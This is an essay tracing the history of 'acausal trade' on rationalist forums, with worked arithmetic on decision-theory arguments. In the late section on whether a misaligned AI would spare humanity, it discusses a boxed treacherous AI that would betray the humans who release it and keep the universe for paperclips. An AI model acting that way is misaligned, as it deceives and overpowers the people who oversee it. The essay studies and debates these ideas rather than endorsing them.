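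The cooperating programs also don't compare payoffs. They cooperate if they find a certain proof, whereas Slepnev's Newcomb agent chooses the action with the highest proved utility. He could not combine the two approaches. To rely on B's cooperation, A would have to prove that B will not find a better argument for defecting. That requires A to assume that B's proof system is consistent, which A can't prove if it uses the same system. Two identical agents with identical payoffs avoid the difficulty because their moves must match, but Slepnev thought that making the payoffs even slightly unequal "breaks everything". He argued that an individual utility maximizer able to handle such games in general would also provide a single correct solution to every bargaining problem, and he doubted, based on the game theory literature, that one exists.

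A comment under *AI cooperation in practice* extends the method to other deals. Programs A and B can each search for a proof that A will carry out one procedure and B another, and each does its part if it finds the proof. Löb's theorem applies as before, so the method can enforce a very uneven deal as easily as a fair one.

However, both programs have to search for a proof about the same deal. In the earlier example of lives and paperclips, the human-built AI and the paperclip maximizer prefer different deals. If both search for a proof that they will carry out the same deal, they will carry it out, whichever deal it is. But if each searches only for a proof about the deal it prefers, neither finds one, and they get nothing.

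## March 2012: the wiki article and its definition

By July 2011, a Less Wrong post had used the name "acausal trade" in its title, but newcomers had to piece together its meaning from comment threads. In March 2012, Joshua Fox, a contributor to the forum, started an article about it on the Less Wrong wiki.

The exact date, 12 March, comes from two later citations, one in the *Acausal trade* entry of Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography and one on the *Acausal trade* page of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Stafforini also edited the EA Forum page, so both citations probably go back to one person's reading of the wiki's history.

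The earliest full text found so far is Fox's *Gems from the Wiki*, a copy of the article that the LessWrong team posted on 13 September 2020. The quotations below come from it. The team credited Fox with most of the work and listed eight other editors, including Nesov. Some of the copy is certainly newer than 2012, because it mentions functional decision theory, a name that dates from 2017, and recommends several papers from 2014 and later. The core is probably original, since a forum post from late 2012 links to the wiki entry and summarises the same idea.

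### The definition, clause by clause

The wiki article's opening sentence describes two agents who "each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it". The agents might be unable to communicate with or affect each other, and might not have "any direct evidence that the other exists".

The definition leaves open when each agent has to benefit. Two civilisations in distant galaxies can both end up with something they wanted, but in Nesov's 2009 fork, the one agent that comes to exist benefits only in expectation, as judged before the fork. Fox must also read benefit this way, because he allows for trade between "impossible possible worlds".

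The article's opening sentence requires each agent to predict what the other wants and do it, but in a trade each agent's cooperation must also depend on the other's. Suppose that two civilisations beyond each other's reach both protect rare species because they enjoy doing so, and each correctly guesses that the other would be pleased. They satisfy the opening sentence, but neither would behave differently if the other let every species die. Fox adds the missing condition further down, where each agent knows that if it defects, the other will probably know this and defect too. In the notation used above for the dispute between Dai and Yudkowsky, the opening sentence requires only a high *q*₁, the chance that the other side cooperates if you do. A trade also requires *q*₀, the chance that it cooperates if you don't, to be much lower.

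The word "might" makes isolation optional in the definition, but the description that follows is stricter. In "truly acausal trade", the agents can't count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement. They may be outside each other's light cones, for example, or in different branches of a quantum multiverse. Fox also includes cases where one agent lives in the other's future. These two are less isolated, because the earlier agent can causally affect the later one, by leaving it a fortune or a ruined planet. Only the later agent's influence on the earlier one has to be acausal, as in Roko's argument.

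An agent without direct evidence of a partner has to estimate how likely one is. Fox suggests that a superintelligence might expect others to exist because greater intelligence is useful for almost any goal. That explains why agents that already exist would try to become more intelligent, but it doesn't tell anyone how often agents arise in the first place or what they want. The estimate matters a great deal. Let *e* be the probability that a suitable partner exists, *C* the cost of doing your part and *G* the value to you of the partner's part. Trading is then worthwhile if

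*e*(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*G* > *C*.

If your partner's part is worth three times what you give up by doing yours, and you would each predict the other perfectly, *e* has to be above one third.

### Twenty players and a billion dollars

Before defining acausal trade, Fox discusses the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which causal reasoning leads both players to defect. Hofstadter's superrationality avoids this outcome. Each player assumes that the others will reason the same way, and makes the choice that works best if everybody makes it.

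The article illustrates this with a game of Hofstadter's. Twenty players who don't know one another's identities can each ask for a billion dollars. If exactly one player asks, that player gets the money; otherwise, nobody gets anything. Players who all reason alike get nothing if they all ask or if none do, so each has to decide at random. If each asks with probability *p*, the probability that exactly one asks is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹, which is highest when *p* is 1/20.

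| Each player's chance of asking | Chance that exactly one asks | Average winnings per player |
|---|---|---|
| 1/40 | 30.9% | $15.5 million |
| 1/20 | 37.7% | $18.9 million |
| 1/10 | 27.0% | $13.5 million |
| 1/2 | 0.002% | $954 |
| 1 | 0% | $0 |

Even at the best setting, the prize goes unclaimed more than 60% of the time. If the players could talk to one another, they would choose one person to ask for the prize and split the money, getting $50 million each.

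A causal reasoner would not stick to a 1/20 chance of asking. If the other nineteen players do, there is a 37.7% chance that none of them asks, so asking for certain is worth an expected $377 million. Asking also never leaves the player worse off. But all twenty players can work this out, and if they all ask, they get nothing.

In this game everyone is in the same position, so each player can predict the others by looking at its own reasoning. According to Fox, Drescher developed the idea into an ethical system, "acausal subjunctive morality", for agents that are identical or at least similar. Such an agent uses facts about its own behaviour, or even its own source code, to guess what the other will do. If it cooperates, it can infer that the other probably cooperates as well. (The article's reference list dates Drescher's book to 1996, ten years too early.)

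Acausal trade "goes one step beyond this", because the agents can be quite unlike each other and want different things. This is a bigger step than the wording suggests, since an agent can't learn much about a very different agent from its own reasoning, and something else has to connect their decisions.

### Predicting a stranger

Fox lists several possible connections between the agents. They might know or guess each other's source code, the case Slepnev had worked on in 2010. They might know that their minds are built alike, so that each one's thinking roughly simulates the other's. They might simulate each other outright or predict each other by analysis, as people do when they imagine how a friend will react. More broadly, he thinks it is enough to know that the other agent is a powerful optimizer, that it can turn resources into utility, and what its utility function is.

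An agent that has never had any sign of its partner is unlikely to know the partner's code, so it has to rely mostly on this general reasoning about optimizers. Fox argues that mutual cooperation is best for both agents "under certain assumptions". If one agent could do best by defecting, then by symmetry so could the other, and both would end up worse off.

This argument relies again on the symmetry that he had just given up. It works for identical players in mirror-image positions, but not for two optimizers with different goals, histories and resources. The article addresses Dai's August 2009 objection, that few builders of AIs may be timeless reasoners, only by saying that neither agent will cooperate if one is "stupid enough to defect" and the other can predict it.

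The section on decision theory is also imprecise. Fox calls acausal trade a special case of updateless decision theory, although one is a kind of exchange and the other is a rule for making choices. He describes the agents' algorithms as causal nodes, which fits Yudkowsky's timeless theory better than Dai's updateless one. He then calls the choice to cooperate "strong Bayesian evidence" about the other agent, as an evidential decision theorist would. For trade with aliens who may well exist, the three theories could all recommend the same thing. They recommend different things when an agent knows that its partner never existed, as in counterfactual mugging.

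### An agent for time and an agent for space

Fox's own example of a trade involves two utility functions, T and S. The most valuable resource is time for T and space for S. An agent that serves T may be in a universe with plenty of space and little time, where it can do almost nothing for T but a lot for S. It might run S's program, on the understanding that S's agent would do the same for T in a universe with plenty of time.

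He gives no figures, so suppose that each agent has a universe to itself, equally likely to be rich in time or in space. A universe is worth 10 to the agent it suits and 1 to the other. If both agents work only for themselves, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If each hands over any universe that suits the other better, it expects 0.5 × 10 from its own universe and 0.5 × 10 from its partner's, or 10 altogether. An agent that agrees to hand over an unsuitable universe loses 0.5 on average and could gain 5, so doing so is worthwhile if *q*₁ exceeds *q*₀ by more than 0.1. Agents this well matched can therefore trade on fairly weak evidence about each other.

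Fox treats acausal trade as an optimization problem, in which the goal is to find the string of code, out of all possible strings, that would produce the most utility for T. If the best result comes when both programs trade, he concludes, "the acausal trade will occur". But the best program for T depends on what S's program does. If S's agent hands over its universe no matter what, T does best with a program that keeps everything, which gives T a utility of 10.5. Searching for the best program produces a trade only if S's program somehow responds to T's. In 2009, a sceptic had made much the same complaint about Nesov's fork.

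Real goals would be more complicated, and an agent might be unable to identify any one partner with a meaningful chance of existing. In Fox's account, the agent instead does "favors" for many possible partners, in proportion to how likely each is to exist. He expects that what it gives and what it gets will balance well enough as the agents become more intelligent, but he doesn't show why. Nesov had defended trading in bulk in a similar way before he gave up the idea.

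### Cheating, and caring about the unreachable

An agent might wait until the other has committed itself and then back out, but Fox replies that a sufficiently intelligent partner would have predicted that too. The partner does not have to predict perfectly. Suppose it always recognises an honest trader, and foresees cheating with probability *d*, in which case it defects. Under the first Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, cheating is then worth 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d* on average, while honest trading is worth 3. Cheating is therefore worse if the partner foresees it more than half the time.

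That sum applies before the partner has acted. Once the partner has done its part, an agent that reconsiders still gains by cheating, like the hitchhiker who has reached the city. The reply therefore works only for agents that stick to their policies.

The other objection is that an agent could hardly care about things it will never interact with and that may not exist. Fox answers that people do this constantly. We are upset by the suffering of strangers in distant countries and of people who died centuries ago. We might be sorry to read that someone had destroyed an ancient artifact, even if other reports suggest it never existed. Some people become attached to characters in novels.

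These examples show that such preferences are possible, which is strictly enough to answer the objection, but they are less useful for identifying which agents have them. A trader also doesn't have to care about its partner. Nesov's paperclip maximizer only needs to care about paperclips in a world it will never reach.

Fox also notes a limit that ordinary trade shares: the weaker side has to be able to do something worthwhile for the stronger.

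### What the article leaves out

The route from the Prisoner's Dilemma through superrationality is a reasonable account of the logic, and Dai's argument of June 2009 began from the same game. But the article doesn't mention that argument, and it omits counterfactual mugging, the fork and the paperclip maximizer that restores humanity, even though Nesov was one of its editors. It also leaves out Shulman, who used the name in June 2010, and Nelson's deterrence plan. A reader would get the impression that the idea passed from Hofstadter to Drescher, but wouldn't learn who took it up after that.

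More importantly, Fox does not discuss how agents that cannot negotiate would settle on the same deal, a problem both Dai and Slepnev had run into. He mentions threats only in a remark about analysing ordinary trade and says nothing about acausal blackmail, perhaps because Yudkowsky's ban was still in force.

People on the forum were still arguing about how threats relate to the terms of a trade. In 2012, on OpenThreadGuy's *Stupid Questions Open Thread Round 3*, someone asked where anyone had shown that a decision theory could be immune to blackmail. One person answered that no satisfactory treatment existed. A commenter then described a seller who would take any price above $10 and a buyer who would pay any price below $20. A seller who refuses to go below $18 is threatening to walk away from a sale that would benefit them both, so two agents committed to ignoring every threat might never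 agree on a price. Acausal traders also have a range of prices to choose from, but they cannot haggle.

### Would every AI end up with the same goals?

In a June 2012 open thread, a reader passed on an argument from a Less Wrong meetup in Seattle and asked what was wrong with it. In the argument, the universe is so big that many civilisations build AIs that will never meet, and most of these AIs follow something like timeless or updateless decision theory. Each AI works out what goals the others are likely to have and trades with them. Since there are so many others, it bargains away most of its influence over its own region. Its original goals then hardly matter, and all the AIs act as if they had one combined utility function.

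This is very close to the conclusion Dai had reached three years earlier, but the reader hadn't seen it before. The reader had also failed to find a good introduction to acausal trade and asked for one. The wiki article was about three months old at the time.

One commenter dropped the word "acausal" and asked whether ordinary trade gives everyone the same utility function. They argued that in a sense it does, citing the Coase theorem, a result in economics about people who can bargain without cost. They took the theorem to imply that perfect bargainers act as if they were maximizing a single measure of welfare, in which the weight of each person's wishes depends on what that person brought to the bargain.

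Another commenter thought the AIs in the argument were making a poor trade, because an agent that cares mostly about home loses by giving up control there for a tiny say over everything else. It would do better to give up influence over faraway places, which the AIs there presumably care about more.

The two replies are compatible. Suppose that each of two AIs gets 10 units of value when its own region serves its goals and 1 unit when the other's region does. If their goals count equally, the combined total is highest when each AI uses all the resources in its own region for its original goals. Both would then be maximizing the same function, but an observer couldn't tell this from either AI's behavior. So an AI's original goals can still strongly influence what it does under a shared utility function. How strongly depends on how much the AIs care about each other's regions.

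The commenter who preferred trading faraway places illustrated an uncomfortable consequence with two alien species from a story by Yudkowsky. Our AI would have to let the Babyeaters go on eating their babies, and in return the Superhappies would not come and cure us of pain against our will. The commenter also imagined a worse bargain with an alien race opposed to us in every way, in which our AI wipes out humanity and theirs wipes out its own makers, each to please the other side. Both AIs would lose by this bargain, so neither would agree to it, unless each side hated the other more than it valued its own survival.

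Much of the thread was about whether an AI could work out alien goals. The reader suggested predicting what kinds of planets exist and how life on them would evolve. A sceptic replied that sexual selection can run away in almost any direction, so evolution might produce practically any goal. Trade would be possible only if some goals were common enough to stand out and specific enough to act on. The reader answered that a rare goal could still matter if the AIs pursuing it had enough resources. If a goal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring, but a million AIs would pursue it if it did, it counts for as much as a goal that a thousand AIs certainly pursue. The arithmetic is right for an agent that values resources linearly, but nobody had better numbers than the reader's, which the sceptic pointed out were "straight out of the air".

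One commenter thought the reader should not have asked in public. The commenter wrote that it was wiser to work through several rounds of implications first, and then decide whether hearing the conclusions would help people. Some members evidently still treated the whole subject as hazardous nearly two years after Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post.

### Possible girlfriends and paperclips

Others treated it as a joke. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu's paper "Possible Girls" starts from modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as ours. If that is true, a girl matching any description you give exists somewhere, even one who knows everything about you and loves you. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, recommended the paper to the forum in a post called *Acausal romance*. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, dates the post to 25 February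 2012, sixteen days before the date given for the wiki article.

One reader complained that every love letter adds to the description of the girl, so writing to her means changing girlfriends. The reply was to choose, from the beginning, a girl who already knows what all the letters will contain. In another exchange, which came closer to the real difficulty, somebody wrote that "the whole idea falls apart" if there is a meaningful way to weigh possible worlds by how much they count. A trader has to consider how probable its partner is and whether the partner's decision depends on the trader's, whereas the lover can pick a partner just by describing her.

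In the thread for basic questions, a reader asked whether the paper implied that gains from acausal trade were incoherent, since imagining someone who imagines you doesn't seem to bring you anything. Somebody explained that the paper was a satire of modal realism. The reader then asked whether acausal trade also relies on modal realism. The trade in Fox's article does not, as long as the partners are in the same universe but out of reach. Trade with an AI that people failed to build is harder to defend without modal realism, and Nesov had done so only by holding that an agent can have preferences about worlds that are not real.

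The wiki article's most direct use that year was in *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?*, a forum post that seems to date from late 2012. The post links to the article and suggests that whoever is simulating us may want to trade. In such a trade, agent P analyses agent Q and finds that Q does something P wants, and that Q can analyse P well enough to know that P returns the favour. P might even return it by running Q. The post also reports an argument from Jaan Tallinn's talk at that year's Singularity Summit that superintelligences might simulate whole histories of the universe to find others to communicate with, perhaps in order to trade. They would spend most of that effort on the period just before superintelligences appear, and we may be living in that period.

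A reader of the post said they were confused and asked whether the idea was that humanity should simulate agents who would like to be simulated and would simulate us. The reply was that simulating an agent is only one way to benefit it. The general rule was to give another agent what it wants if it would give us what we want in other conditions or in another part of the multiverse.

The reader applied this to an AI that fills the universe with smiles and another that fills it with paperclips. The first should make some paperclips because the second will make some smiles. To the reader, this seemed to require each AI to treat the situation as Newcomb's problem, with the other as its reliable predictor, but the situation looked more like a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against a stranger. Either the two AIs had no reason to think they were similar enough to cooperate, or they could check up on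 each other, in which case "acausal" was a misleading name. Somebody answered that nearly all the decision theories popular on the forum cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The response was that they cooperate with themselves but not with a program that always defects. One participant called the reader's point an important objection and put off answering it.

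## 2013 to 2026: how later writers changed the definition

The opening sentence of Fox's 2012 wiki article, *Acausal trade*, has hardly changed. The versions last edited in June 2022 and June 2025 begin with the same definition, and the rest of their text differs by little more than a corrected spelling. The definition was still there in late April 2026. But writers after 2012 disagreed about which exchanges it should cover and about what makes one agent's decision depend on another's.

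### Agents in separate rooms

Stuart Armstrong had written up the story of the baron and the countess in 2010. In May 2017 he started a series of posts called *Acausal trade* by admitting that he had never really understood the subject. His model has several rooms, and the agent in room *i* exists with probability *pᵢ* and has utility *uᵢ*. Each agent acts only in its own room, where it can lower its own utility to raise another agent's. The agents never meet, and they may be unsure who else exists or what the others want.

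Armstrong left out several difficulties on purpose. He kept the number of rooms finite, because it is unclear how to rank infinitely many disconnected pieces of a world. He also avoided the bargaining problem by defining a deal as fair if both sides gain the same amount, each measured by its own utility function.

His most important restriction excluded "trade before existence". In his model, an agent owes nothing to the version of itself that would have maximized a different utility function had events gone differently. This excludes Nesov's fork. Suppose you lose *C* by doing your part and gain *G* if your partner does theirs, and each of you reliably does your part if the other would. Before anyone exists, you compare *p*₁*C* with *p*₂*G*, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances that you and your partner will exist. Once you exist, you compare *C* with *G* times the chance that your partner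 exists too. If the rooms are independent, that chance is still *p*₂ and a trade may be worthwhile. In the fork, your existence rules out your partner's, so the chance is zero and you keep everything.

Armstrong's model therefore allows trade with aliens who may exist, but not the trade in which a paperclip maximizer restores humanity for the sake of an AI nobody built. He warned that lifting this restriction could change the subject radically, perhaps until every agent maximized one universal utility function. Dai had reached a similar conclusion in June 2009.

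In March 2015 Armstrong also suggested a patch to stop a particular agent from trading acausally, then asked whether he had damaged the whole trade network. If designers can patch their agents, every trader should expect fewer partners and so has less reason to offer anything.

In December 2019, in a post tagged *Acausal trade*, he noticed that one of his methods for preventing trade worked against a copy of yourself in the next universe but failed against a copy in the next room, because you will interact with that second copy after you have both decided. He proposed calling trade "fully" acausal when the agents' futures never interact. The only commenter preferred to call the next-room case "pre-causal acausal trade", arguing that the underlying phenomenon is the same in both cases.

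### Cooperation through correlated decisions

In Fox's article, agents cooperate because each can predict the other. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) relies instead on the similarity between agents' reasoning, so you don't need to model any particular partner. If you think it through and are kind to other value systems, that is evidence that agents elsewhere who think as you do will also be kind.

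He adapts a game from Hofstadter in which twenty people each receive the same letter and answer C or D. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen people $2, and answering D gives you $5. If everyone answers C, each gets $38, and if everyone answers D, each gets $5. Whatever the others do, you get $5 more by answering D. Let *q*₁ be the chance that each other player answers C if you do, and *q*₀ the chance if you answer D. Your expected payoff in dollars is then 38*q*₁ for C and 5 + 38*q*₀ for D, so C is better if *q*₁ exceeds *q*₀ by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

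With 1,001 players, the necessary margin falls to 0.25 percentage points. In 2009 Nesov did not know how to use a "minuscule amount of dependence" between strangers, and a large enough population is one possible answer. Oesterheld argues that we probably live in such a population, because the universe, or a multiverse, is likely to be vast. He counts a single infinite universe as a multiverse for this purpose. The calculation works only if one choice can benefit many agents at once, as it can when they share values that you can advance in your part of the universe.

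For example, suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little of it remains. They could reduce it a little further and gain 1 unit of value, or build a happy society full of art and science, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. An art lover elsewhere, whose world is already interesting enough, may be able to relieve a great deal of suffering with little effort. If the two reason alike, each can treat their own decision to help the other's values as evidence that the other will do the same.

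Oesterheld's account doesn't require any two agents to benefit each other. He says you should help even cooperators who can do nothing for you, because your decision may correlate with those of agents who can help you but whom you cannot help. In Fox's article, by contrast, the weaker side must have something worthwhile to offer the stronger.

Oesterheld wants every cooperator to maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, in order to get all the gains. This again resembles Dai's compromise among all reflective agents, but Oesterheld has to estimate what those agents value, and he thinks biological and cultural evolution give us at least weak evidence. Other writers later called his idea evidential cooperation in large worlds, and some treat it as a kind of acausal trade. One commenter distinguished the two, arguing that agents in classic acausal trade simulate each other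 to make otherwise unrelated decisions depend on each other, whereas Oesterheld's agents can cooperate only where that dependence already exists.

### The EA Forum's four definitions

Aaron Gertler wrote the EA Forum's first definition of acausal trade in December 2020, and two other editors revised it over the next three years.

| Date | Editor | Are the agents causally cut off? | What does each agent predict? |
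|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Aaron Gertler | Not mentioned | The other's decisions |
| March 2021 | MichaelA | Yes | The other's decisions, well enough to allow cooperation |
| March 2022 | Pablo Stafforini | Yes | The other's decisions, well enough for each to benefit the other |
| March 2023 | Pablo Stafforini | Yes | What the other wants |

MichaelA added the missing condition that the agents be isolated, because people who trade in the ordinary way can often predict each other's decisions too. In 2023 Stafforini adopted part of the wiki's wording, which he considered clearer. The result is easier to read, but like the wiki's opening sentence, it doesn't make either side's cooperation depend on the other's. The three earlier versions came closer to doing so, because they had the agents predict each other's decisions. EA Forum editors kept the word "speculative", which the wiki's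 definition has never included.

### Critch's case for norms

In March 2023 Andrew Critch argued that people had focused too much on deals between two civilisations, especially frightening deals. In the usual story, civilisation A simulates civilisation B, which is simulating A, and so on. Critch thought it would take much less computation for each to write out an argument about the other. He pointed to Payor's lemma, a simpler relative of the theorem behind Slepnev's cooperating programs. As before, □*x* means that *x* has a proof. By the lemma, if a formal system proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, it also proves *x*.

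1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*), which is true whatever *x* says.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*), because line 1 has a proof.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, by assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□*x* → *x*), because line 4 has a proof.
6. *x*, from lines 3 and 5.

Let *x* be the statement that a group of civilisations upholds some norm. The assumption is then that they will uphold the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would be enough to make *x* true. The reasoning ends after six lines, although it sounds circular.

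Critch's second point was that a civilisation would do better to work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole values than to look for individual partners, since many others could then reward it at once. The civilisation could also help decide what the others value or tolerate, for instance by refusing certain trades. He thought moral philosophers had long been doing something like this without describing it in these terms.

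His main candidates for widely shared norms concern boundaries. People should get consent before entering someone's home, and aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth or filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. Boundaries of some kind, from cell membranes to national borders, seem to exist wherever there are separate living things.

This partly answers Dai's 2010 question about how traders could find each other among so many possible minds, since they might not need to if a few simple norms stand out to nearly everyone. But Payor's lemma works for any *x* that satisfies the assumption, so it can't be used to work out which norm civilisations would start from. Critch makes boundaries sound plausible but postpones much of the argument for them. A commenter also objected that more powerful beings seem to need cooperation less. Critch did not expect AIs to discover and obey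 these norms automatically, and he said the norms did not solve AI safety.

### Would a misaligned AI spare humanity?

Nesov lost much of his confidence in global acausal trade, but his example of the paperclip maximizer persisted. By 2022 people were often suggesting that a misaligned AI (previously called an Unfriendly AI) might leave humanity a few stars for reasons of decision theory. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), wrote a long rebuttal that October, with some help from Yudkowsky.

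Soares said people mistook agents that follow theories like Dai's and Yudkowsky's for friendly ones. If a being called Omicron fills both of Newcomb's boxes regardless of what such an agent will do, the agent takes both, because its choice doesn't affect the contents. It also defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Yudkowsky commented that he doubted he had ever called such agents friendly to each other, as opposed to good at coordinating. In 2009 he had told Dai that his theory was "not for cooperating".

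In Soares's view, humans dealing with a misaligned AI are much like the rock. Suppose you have one locked up and think there is a 50% chance that it would give you half the universe if released. That is an expected quarter of the universe, which may look better than waiting for somebody else's AI. But if you would release a treacherous AI on the same evidence, then *q*₁ equals *q*₀, and the AI gets twice as many paperclips by keeping everything. Your decision has to depend on what this particular AI would do much later, so you would have to understand its mind in detail, and also specify what you wanted in terms it couldn't misread. Soares thought that anyone who could do all this could more easily build a Friendly AI.

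He did not change his mind when the request was for a single star system instead of half the universe. He estimated that a star system was about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so an AI would refuse if it was confident enough that your choice had never depended on the AI's choice. He compared the evidence needed to about 75 coin tosses, and thought a superintelligence could gather that much by studying how humans decide.

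These arguments concern deals that humans make themselves, whereas in Nesov's example a Friendly AI in a different possible world provides the resources. Ryan Greenblatt agreed with Soares about large shares of the universe, but objected that the serious question was whether an AI would use between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on existing humans. Another commenter, interstice, asked about nearby quantum branches where people had built a Friendly AI. If success is at all likely, those branches might have enough weight to provide the resources.

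Soares replied that our giving success a 20% chance does not mean that people succeed in 20% of the branches that start from here. The outcome may be practically settled already without our knowing which way. If success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, the successful branches have a combined weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. Soares estimated that the survivors would struggle to buy one star for the losers with everything they owned. By his figure for a star system, they could buy about 26, but nobody would spend everything. A millionth of their resources would buy about 0.00003 of a star system.

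Another participant answered that a Friendly AI's trading partners could replace the branch weight with the probability that the AI exists, estimated before considering the logical facts that determine whether humanity was competent enough to build it. Soares had suggested an 85% chance that no branch contains our Friendly AI, which leaves a 15% chance that one does. For the same offer of a millionth, a paperclip maximizer that values paperclips linearly could then give up as much as 0.15/0.85 × 10⁻⁶ of its universe, or more than 10¹⁷ star systems, without expecting to lose.

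The disagreement is therefore largely the same as the one over counterfactual mugging when a digit of pi replaces the coin. The participant made that comparison too, and guessed that if a misaligned AI took over and nothing that took fewer resources saved humanity, some such insurance had a 30% chance of saving a substantial part of it. Soares doubted that competent civilisations would insure ones that never had a real chance, when they could insure each other. He also expected other buyers to compete for the AI's resources.

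Some participants were optimistic because they thought people would accept a small loss in good worlds for a small gain in bad ones. One said that a moderately large utopia that included them and their loved ones would satisfy nearly all their preferences. Soares suspected that one big universe might be more than twice as good as two small ones. If he is right, human values have increasing returns, and this kind of insurance looks like a bad trade.

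A different objection to Nesov's example came up in the comments. To give something up on these grounds, an AI may have to reason as if it did not yet know what its values would be. One commenter placed most of their hope in an AI reasoning this way. Another thought it required far too much updatelessness, since an AI that already knows its values seems to have no incentive to disregard them. People had raised much the same objection in 2009 about an agent built after the coin toss.

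Simulations, which Rolf Nelson had proposed in 2007, returned as a way around this problem. Imagine two different AIs, one real and one simulated, that can't tell which they are. Giving up a planet in the simulation earns ten real planets, while giving one up in the real world earns nothing. An AI should give up the planet if it thinks the chance that it is simulated is above 1/11, and here the chance is one half. Soares answered that real simulators would not know which AI to simulate. If they had to guess among 2^*N* equally likely kinds, he argued, a given AI would be about 2^*N* times more likely to be real than simulated, unless they ran an enormous number of simulations. With these stakes, the AI should keep its planet if *N* is 4 or more. His opponent saw no reason why a young AI should know so much about which AIs really exist.

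Soares allowed that an AI might store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens it met later. He would not call that a trade by humans, who would have lost their part of the universe and would depend on the aliens' kindness.

### Recent discussions

In a September 2025 post listed under *Acausal trade*, Aram Ebtekar asked for help understanding how trades across a multiverse work. In another, from April 2026, Zach Stein-Perlman proposed that each universe should specialise in the goods for which it has a comparative advantage, an idea Nesov had touched on in 2010. In the forum note *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, online by May 2026, Tom Davidson suggests that traders would particularly want to simulate our period because it comes right before civilisations can make binding deals. He adds that even a simulation made for entertainment would contain information about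 who ends up with power and what they value, which its makers could sell to traders.

In March 2026 a forum member called edgecase64 tried to replace the word "acausal", distinguishing trades based on interaction from trades based on information. In a trade based on information, you might learn that a vanished civilisation cared about apples in particular places, and that its descendants would probably give $50 to your favourite charity if you put an apple in the right spot. You might do it, although you would never meet them or see the donation.

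One reader pointed out that the apple still causes the donation in this example. In a trade that is acausal in both directions, the donor only predicts whether you will leave an apple. Unless that prediction depends on what you actually do, you might as well keep the apple. Another reader thought there could be just as many civilisations that hate apples being left in that spot and would donate to the "Puppy-Kicking Foundation".

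The comment that describes acausal trade as "about expanding the scope of coordination" is from the same discussion. It proposes that the parties adopt a contract, meaning a fairly simple computation that they allow to influence their actions. They choose it based on what kind of contract it is, before they know what it will require them to do. The contract then computes a joint policy for everyone who has adopted it, so nobody has to simulate anyone else's whole mind.

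In a similar discussion, a sceptic asked how you could know that a "giant messy agent" somewhere would follow the contract instead of laughing at you for wasting resources. The reply was that you only have to follow the contract, while its terms account for the whole class of agents who might adopt it. This makes the partner easier to reason about, but agents who cannot communicate still have to choose compatible contracts, much as Slepnev's programs had to look for a proof about the same deal.

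Dai seems no more confident about strangers' decisions than he was in 2009. In an undated comment that appears to be his, from a conversation about investing in the AI company Anthropic (founded in 2021), he says he is "very confused" about how to apply updateless and related theories in practice. His best guess is that logical correlation between humans is minimal, and he mostly relies on ordinary causal game theory and common-sense ethics.
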